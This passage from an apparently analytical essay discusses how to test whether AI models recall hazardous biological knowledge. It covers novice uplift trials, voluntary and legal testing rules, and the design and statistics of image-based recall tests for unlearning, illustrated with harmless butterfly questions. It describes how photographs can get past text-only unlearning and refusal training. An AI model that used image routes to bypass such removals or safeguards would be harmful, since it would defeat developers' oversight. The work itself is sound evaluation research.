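A third objection is that question-and-answer tests cannot measure some of the obstacles to making a biological weapon. Many sceptics think the main one is practical skill, particularly the kind that people learn with their hands and find difficult to put into words. Another is access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg agree that developers' tests mostly miss both, but suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill. They note that expert virologists do not seem to treat it as much more important than other obstacles.

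Images could weaken part of the sceptics' argument. In the alum example, a beginner whose crystals turn out cloudy may not know which details to describe, but can send a photograph. If the model recognises the problem and recalls its usual cause, it has supplied knowledge that the beginner could not have asked for in words. A test with photographs would therefore cover more of the practical problem than a written one, but not the manual skill the work also requires.

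Ho and Berg's essay seems to have drawn no direct published rebuttal, and later work mostly tries to fill the gaps it identified. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting what chemical and biological tests measure, how developers conduct them and how the results affect decisions. Two STREAM contributors, Luca Righetti and Seth Donoughe, had commented on a draft of the essay. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other main response came from researchers who studied the question in a laboratory.

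### Trials with people

A benchmark measures what a model can answer, while an uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. The trial's result therefore also depends on whether people ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and can carry out the advice.

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in the summer of 2025. The research organisation Active Site, working with one of the contributors to METR (2026), recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use language models or to rely on the internet alone. The participants had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks representing parts of a virology workflow. The organisers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their safety classifiers switched off, so those filters did not cause the result.

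In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The percentages correspond to four of 77 people and five of 76. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an approximate standard error of

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 points. A rough 95% range therefore runs from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about six. With so few successes the approximation is crude, but it shows why the result cannot rule out a modest benefit.

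In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site similarly notes that one or two participants could have changed the result. Completing the sequence requires success at every task, so the chance of completing it becomes small even when each task is manageable. With three independent tasks and a 50% success rate on each, the chance would be 12.5%. Separate tasks and subtasks, where success rates were closer to half, allow a more precise comparison. The researchers pooled results across tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

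Novices gained far more on questions they could answer at a computer. Across eight biology benchmarks, those with access to models were about four times as accurate as a control group without access. The contrast supports Ho and Berg's warning against treating benchmark scores as a measure of practical help. But the trials used different participants and tasks, so they do not show how much of the benefit disappears in the laboratory.

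Incorrect advice from the models probably contributed to the weak laboratory result, in addition to participants' lack of manual skill. SecureBio and RAND analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that such advice was common, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models might therefore help more, as they did in a later Anthropic trial of virology tasks outside the laboratory (summarised in *Section 2*). Participants using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6.

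Researchers in the laboratory trial randomly assigned access to models, not the type of input, so the completion rates cannot show whether photographs helped participants or how many participants sent any. Beginners have obvious reasons to photograph a failed experiment, so participants' conversations with the models could be valuable evidence. Researchers could compare advice that followed a photograph with advice that followed a written description, and check whether errors came from misreading the image or from missing knowledge.

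People's choice of which problems to photograph would affect even that comparison. They might take pictures mainly when they could not describe what had gone wrong, and those cases would probably be harder. A fairer trial would randomly assign participants with access to a model to use either text alone or text with images. This would measure the practical value of images, but a difference between the groups would not show which facts the model's weights stored, because photographs also supply new information.

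### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

Few rules require developers to test whether their models recall hazardous scientific knowledge from images, and the most specific guidance is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but does not prescribe a set of image questions on biology.

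The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Signatories agree to evaluate their models on the types of input and output, such as text or images, that are relevant to each systemic risk. This is a good reason to include photographs when testing the biological risks of models that accept them. Signatories still have room to judge when images are relevant, and the Code does not require them to compare recall from names with recall from pictures.

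The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on managing misuse of AI models is voluntary, as are the Frontier Model Forum's papers. The forum's work can lead companies to disclose more or less. It helps companies share the virology test, but OpenAI cites the forum's work on information hazards to explain why it keeps its detailed threat scenarios private.

Outside testers also follow voluntary standards. SecureBio says it aims to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for transparent independent assessments, and it publishes a technical report with its methods and limitations. Developers can likewise choose whether to adopt STREAM. Reporting text and image results separately would suit STREAM's purpose well, because readers need to know which inputs a developer tested to understand what the score covers.

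## What a sound multimodal test needs

The EU's Code of Practice and the voluntary standards leave the design of a test to whoever runs it. Researchers have published experiments using most of the methods needed to test recall from images, nearly always on harmless subjects, but no one seems to have combined these methods for hazardous science. Such a test would also need methods that have been proposed but not yet tried.

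### One fact in three forms

Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget that monarch caterpillars eat milkweed. A tester can ask for the fact by naming the butterfly, by showing a picture of it, or by describing it without the name. The table lists these three forms of the question and two checks.

| Form | Question | Image | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Which plant do monarch caterpillars eat? | Random pixels | Ashok and colleagues |
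| Shown | Which plant do this species' caterpillars eat? | Photograph of a monarch | Ashok and colleagues |
| Described | Which plant do the caterpillars of the orange butterfly with black veins and white-spotted black edges eat? | Random pixels | Proposal |
| Guessing check | Which plant do this species' caterpillars eat? | Random pixels | Ashok and colleagues |
| Recognition check | Which species is this? | Photograph of a monarch | Ashok and colleagues |

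UNLINK-VL also used matched pairs, which is good support for using named and shown forms of each question. If the text and image questions were unrelated, a difference in score might only mean that one set was harder.

Ashok and colleagues sent an uninformative picture with the named question, so the model processed an image in either case. UNLINK-VL sent the named question alone. Including the picture makes the comparison cleaner, but a tester should repeat some named questions without it, because most written tests have no image.

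The picture should contain only one possible subject. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a photograph with an apple and an orange, where "What colour is the object in the image?" has two expected answers instead of the one for "What colour is an apple?" Scientific figures often show several things, so a tester may have to mark the intended one with an arrow.

The described form is a proposal that would fill a gap in the evidence. One of UNLINK-VL's two forms has a picture, and only the other has the subject's name, so when text-only unlearning fails to carry over to pictures, the cause could be the added picture or the missing name. Suppose a model fails when the question uses the name "monarch" but answers correctly from both the description and the photograph. The removal then depended on the name, and any question that avoided the name might get around it. If the model answers correctly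 only from the photograph, the picture itself matters.

Good descriptions are hard to write. The one in the table also fits the viceroy, a butterfly distinguished mainly by a black line across the hind wing and by caterpillars that eat willow. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark on safety in daily life, had a similar problem when it replaced images with captions. Two of three models did no better and the third improved only slightly, which the researchers attributed to captions leaving out fine visual details. A tester should therefore check that the original model can identify the subject from the description, just as with the photograph.

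### Guessing, recognition and familiar pictures

The guessing check measures how often a model can answer from the wording alone. Ashok and colleagues combined the answers from several uninformative images so that an odd reaction to any one of them would matter less. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of harmful requests, crossed three kinds of question with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, random noise and a harmless photograph. A recall test could also include a photograph of an unrelated subject, such as a frog. If the model still answers "milkweed" when shown the frog, its answer doesn't depend on seeing the monarch.

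Recognition checks are well tried, but their timing matters when a developer has altered the model. Liu and colleagues chose the subjects for UNLINK-VL by checking recognition before unlearning. Some removals in PPU-Bench worked by destroying recognition. If a tester ran the check after such a removal and dropped the items the model no longer recognized, they would discard the evidence of what the removal did. It would be better to choose the questions using the original model, then test recognition again on the altered model and record it as a separate result.

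Applying Ashok and colleagues' filter for known facts to an altered model could likewise discard facts that the model recalls only from the photograph. A safer but untested rule is to keep a question if the original model answers it reliably in any of the three forms.

The test pictures should also differ from those used in unlearning, as they do in UNLINK-VL, because models in PPU-Bench recalled some of the forgotten facts when shown new photographs. The model may also have seen a test picture during its original training. Rayeed and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their benchmark, which uses public images. A tester could avoid this by taking new photographs, with several of each subject so that one awkward angle doesn't decide the result.

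### When the wording gives the picture away

Leakage occurs when a question's wording reveals what the image shows, so the model can answer without using the image. "Which plant do this migrating orange butterfly's caterpillars eat?" leaks, because most people who know the answer would not need the photograph. If a developer has removed the fact by training on text, a leaky question largely repeats the written test.

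In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why Chakraborty and colleagues' text-only unlearning had worked so well on harmful requests with images. They suspected that the wording of the test requests already revealed the harm, so a model could refuse without looking at the image.

Researchers ran a safety classifier on four existing collections, with and without the images. The classifier rated only 0.3% to 0.9% of the examples unsafe with the image and safe without it. A classifier that mostly ignored images would produce the same figures, so the researchers' training experiments are better evidence.

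They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to respond safely, using either text alone or images with text. On SafeBench, one of the leaky collections, 96.4% of its responses were safe after text-only fine-tuning and 99.2% after fine-tuning with images. They then built a benchmark of 2,241 requests by rewriting each harmful question until its wording was harmless, pairing it with an image that supplied the missing part, and filtering the results with GPT-4o and by hand. On this benchmark, 6.6% of the original model's responses were safe. That rose to 14.0% after text-only fine-tuning, 21.3% after fine-tuning with images, and 35.5% after the best method that used images.

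Hu and colleagues conclude that text-only training is enough for leaky tests but falls behind on leak-free ones. Their leak-free results for Qwen2-VL-7B show a more modest gap. Text-only fine-tuning raised the model's share of safe responses from 13.8% to 67.4%, and fine-tuning with images raised it to 78.4%, so text alone achieved 83% of the improvement that images did. Leakage probably explains some of the success of text-only refusal training, but in this model most of the effect carried over to images without it.

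One proposal is to use the same rewriting method in a recall test, to hide the subject instead of the harm. Another precaution comes from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, which paired every image in one of its collections with the same neutral question. A tester could ask "Which plant do this species' caterpillars eat?" about 30 different butterflies. The wording then can't reveal the species, and if the answers vary enough, a model that always answers "milkweed" will score poorly.

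Even carefully worded questions may contain patterns that no reader would spot. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A tester with a large question set could train a similar model to measure how well the answers can be guessed from the text alone. Rayeed and colleagues warn that a text-only model might do better than the simple rules they used to estimate guessing.

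Leakage varies widely between subjects. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, so an average for the whole benchmark could hide domains where the image hardly matters.

Comparing answers with and without the image is still an indirect check of whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers that may not depend on the image, but treats the label as a proxy because the output alone is not enough to determine what the model relied on.

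Missing images can also cause scoring problems. When Hu and colleagues removed the images from 200 of their requests, Qwen2-VL-7B's refusal rate rose from 1.0% to 19.5%, although the wording was harmless. Some of these "refusals" may have been complaints that there was no picture. Testers should count such replies separately.

### What to measure

A tester should report accuracy for each input type, with the subject named, shown in an image or described. When the subject is shown, the tester should report accuracy both on all questions and on only those whose subjects the original model recognised. The score on all questions is closer to what a user would get, while the score on recognised subjects is closer to a measure of recall. The gap between two input types is the difference in accuracy on the same questions. These measures follow the recall experiments.

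For a developer who has tried to remove knowledge, the more useful figure is the share of the original knowledge that remains:

share left = (accuracy after − floor) / (accuracy before − floor)

The floor is the score a model gets when it has no way to identify the subject or know the answer. Subtracting it can greatly change how much performance a model appears to retain. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B kept 45% of its WMDP biology score but only 11% of its margin above guessing. If the original model scored close to the floor, the share of its margin retained is too unstable to be worth reporting.

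The tester calculates this share for each input type and reports the highest as the main result. This proposed worst-input measure suits hazardous knowledge because a user can choose whichever input works, so a good result with text does not make up for a poor one with pictures.

UNLINK-VL's published accuracies show how much the choice matters. The table covers full-parameter NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the floor is zero because the model gave free-form answers. The worst case is the larger share for facts the model should forget and the smaller share for facts it should keep.

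| Facts | Unlearning used | Left in text test (%) | Left in picture test (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | Text | 58.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| To forget | Pictures | 73.9 | 54.7 | 73.9 |
| To keep | Text | 81.9 | 85.3 | 81.9 |
| To keep | Pictures | 84.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Text unlearning would come out ahead on a written test alone, but the worst-input measure reverses the order. Either way, the model loses about 18% of the facts it should have kept.

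Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate how much knowledge remains, especially when more input types are tested. Testers should therefore choose the input types in advance and publish the share for each.

Results should list refusals in a separate column for each input type, because refusals may change with the input. *Text2VLM* (2025) converted written safety tests into versions with images and found that several older models refused harmful requests less often in those versions. *CSR-Bench* (2026) concludes that safeguards often respond to explicit warning signs in the text or the image alone and miss risks that arise only when the two are combined.

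Leaving refusals out of the score does not make the comparison fair, because the remaining questions can differ between models, as Reflection AI cautions. In a matched test, the tester can compare results only on facts for which the model did not refuse in either form, and report how many facts remain. People should also read a sample of each type of reply, since automatic scorers disagreed badly in the experiments on suppressing harmful answers.

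The answer format can distort a score. The answer template in Reflection AI's multiple-choice instructions contained a dollar sign, which some models copied into their replies. The scoring software then treated clear answers as missing until the company corrected for this.

The last measure is retained ability on harmless science, tested in the same three forms. UNLINK-VL supports testing related facts with both text and pictures. For hazardous biology, the related facts would be ordinary biology that students and doctors need. A general test is also useful because a broken model can appear very safe. When Hu and colleagues applied Chakraborty and colleagues' unlearning method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, 99.8% of the model's responses on SafeBench were safe, but the model scored zero on a general test of visual ability, where it kept repeating itself.

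### How many questions

A score based on a limited number of questions is uncertain. For accuracy p on n independent questions, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Reflection AI used the written part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 107 questions. A model that scores 50% on that many questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 9.5 percentage points either side. Meta used a 101-question written subset for Code World Model, which gives about 9.8 points either side.

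This formula fails near zero, where a developer hopes an altered model will score. If the model gets none of 107 questions right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to about 3.5%. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of how models combine visual and written facts, reports Wilson intervals for both kinds of input.

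Running each question several times averages out some of the variation between attempts, but it does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Both Reflection AI and Lau and colleagues ran their models three times. Lau and colleagues' published intervals cover only the variation between attempts. With 161 tasks and a score of 26.5%, the choice of tasks could add up to seven percentage points of uncertainty in either direction.

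Matched questions allow a more sensitive comparison. Suppose a tester asks 200 harmless questions by name and by picture, with these invented results:

| | Right from picture | Wrong from picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right from name | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong from name | 40 | 85 |

The model scores 37.5% from names and 50% from pictures, with separate 95% intervals of roughly 31–44% and 43–57%. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* warns against concluding from the overlap that there is no clear difference, because overlapping intervals are not a test when both scores come from the same items.

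McNemar's test is the usual choice here. It uses only the questions on which the two forms disagree:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

Here b is the number of items the model got right only from the picture, and c is the number it got right only from the name. If neither form had an advantage, each of the 55 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It would reach 11.4 less than once in a thousand tests, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimated gap is 12.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 20.

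*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for a very similar problem, comparing prompts in Chinese and English. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. In the example, this gives 10.5 and the conclusion is the same.

The counts, unlike the two scores, also show that at least one form elicits the answer to 115 of the 200 questions (57.5%), more than either form does alone. This is arguably the better estimate of what a determined user could get, although two attempts also allow more lucky guesses.

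The tester should ask the original and altered models the same questions and compare their gaps question by question, because a gap in the altered model may have existed before the removal.

### Planning for small gaps and related questions

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a method for choosing the number of questions in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% level, his formula for paired right-or-wrong answers can be written as

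N = 7.85 · (d − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the gap and d is the share of questions on which the results of the two forms differ. If d is 27.5%, as in the example, detecting a gap of 12.5 points takes about 130 questions, 10 points about 210, and 5 points about 860. A test with 200 questions can therefore detect a large failure of transfer but would often miss a small one.

Standard sample-size calculators can mislead. Kotawala finds that comparing 65% with 60% requires 1,028 questions, but that users of three common tools can easily get 515 by applying a correction meant for a different case.

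These figures assume that the questions are independent. Five questions about the same butterfly are not, because a model that fails to recognise it will probably fail all five from the picture. With m questions per subject and a correlation r between the differences within a subject, the effective number of questions shrinks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · r

If the 200 questions covered 40 subjects and r were 0.2, the factor would be 1.8, leaving the equivalent of about 111 questions. Dividing the test statistic by 1.8 gives 6.3, still above 3.84. In other cases, the adjustment can change the conclusion. Kotawala examined nine comparisons between neighbouring models on a public ranking based on 12,032 questions. Four fell short of his standard when he treated the questions as independent, and six did when he grouped them by subject. For the same total number of questions, a recall test would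 be more informative if it covered more subjects with fewer questions on each.

Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. If 13 models had no real gap and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would still be 49%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) develops a fuller method that handles several models and related questions together.

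### Handling the questions and images safely

Researchers have worked out safe practices for written tests of hazardous knowledge but far fewer for image-based tests, so most of what follows is a proposal.

A tester can develop most of the test using harmless science. Questions about butterflies, minerals and school laboratory equipment are enough to check whether the questions give away their answers, whether the scorer works and how many questions the test needs. Only the final version needs to cover sensitive subjects, and it should use proxy questions, as WMDP does.

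Experts should then review each picture together with its question and answer, because automatic screening of the pictures alone is not enough. Hu and colleagues ran two detectors of unsafe images on VLSBench, and neither flagged a single picture, although every request was unsafe when the picture and text were combined. The same could happen with science questions, where a harmless photograph and a harmless question might together point to something that neither reveals alone. Reviewers should also check the background of each picture, since a label on a bottle or a page on a desk may disclose more than the subject does or give the model the answer.

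Restricting access to the finished set keeps sensitive combinations of text and image away from people who might misuse them, which is why Hu and colleagues limit VLSBench to authorised researchers. It also keeps the questions out of training data. Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks for this reason. They found that merely mentioning a benchmark's name raised models' scores, which suggests that the models had learned something about it in training.

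Scoring guides need the same care as questions. In one of Reflection AI's trials with people, the experts who wrote the scoring guide left out several key items so that it would not be a source of dangerous information. This made the score less complete.

Secrecy makes results harder to check. Rayeed and colleagues published every answer their models gave, and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* released its raw scores, so anyone can recalculate the results. Researchers testing hazardous knowledge can't do this, but they can publish the four counts in a table like the one above for each pair of input types. A reader needs only these counts to repeat McNemar's test, and they reveal no question or picture. Results for narrow topics should stay private, because an attacker could use a list of the subjects on which pictures work best to decide where to start.

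### Cost, experts and the case for written tests

A sound test can be affordable because it can be much smaller than WMDP. WMDP's written questions cost about $48 each, and a matched question would cost more because it needs several pictures, a description and extra review. But even at five times that price, 200 matched questions would cost about $48,000, which is little for a company that trains large models. Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. In the 40 comparisons that Kotawala examined, a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Running costs are manageable too, because testers with small budgets can use a sample of the questions. Rayeed and colleagues offer a sample of 12,000 from their 1.86 million.

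A shortage of experts is harder to overcome, because few people can judge both whether a virology question is sound and whether it is safe to ask. Language models could take over some of the routine work on the harmless questions. Reflection AI describes checking its training questions this way, by having a model solve each one several times. If the model's answers agree with one another but not with the reference answer, the reference is probably wrong. Experts could then spend their time on the sensitive questions. However, Asadi and colleagues name questions written by language models as one source of the hidden patterns that let other models guess.

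Some critics may also argue that the pictures are themselves hazardous. A detailed schematic can convey more than a paragraph, and a collection of them would be dangerous if it leaked. Testers can reduce this risk by using pictures that identify a subject without explaining how to do anything, such as photographs of common instruments. But this leaves out the technical figures that might matter most. Testers could use harmless schematics, such as radio circuits, to check whether models recall more from diagrams than from photographs, but the result might not hold for biology.

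The best argument for written tests is that they are a cheap first screen. If a model still answers written questions about the removed subject, the removal has not worked, and the developer can revise it without paying for photographs. In UNLINK-VL, even the most effective text-only unlearning would have failed at this stage. Models that pass still need image tests, so developers pay for those only when a removal looks successful on the written test.
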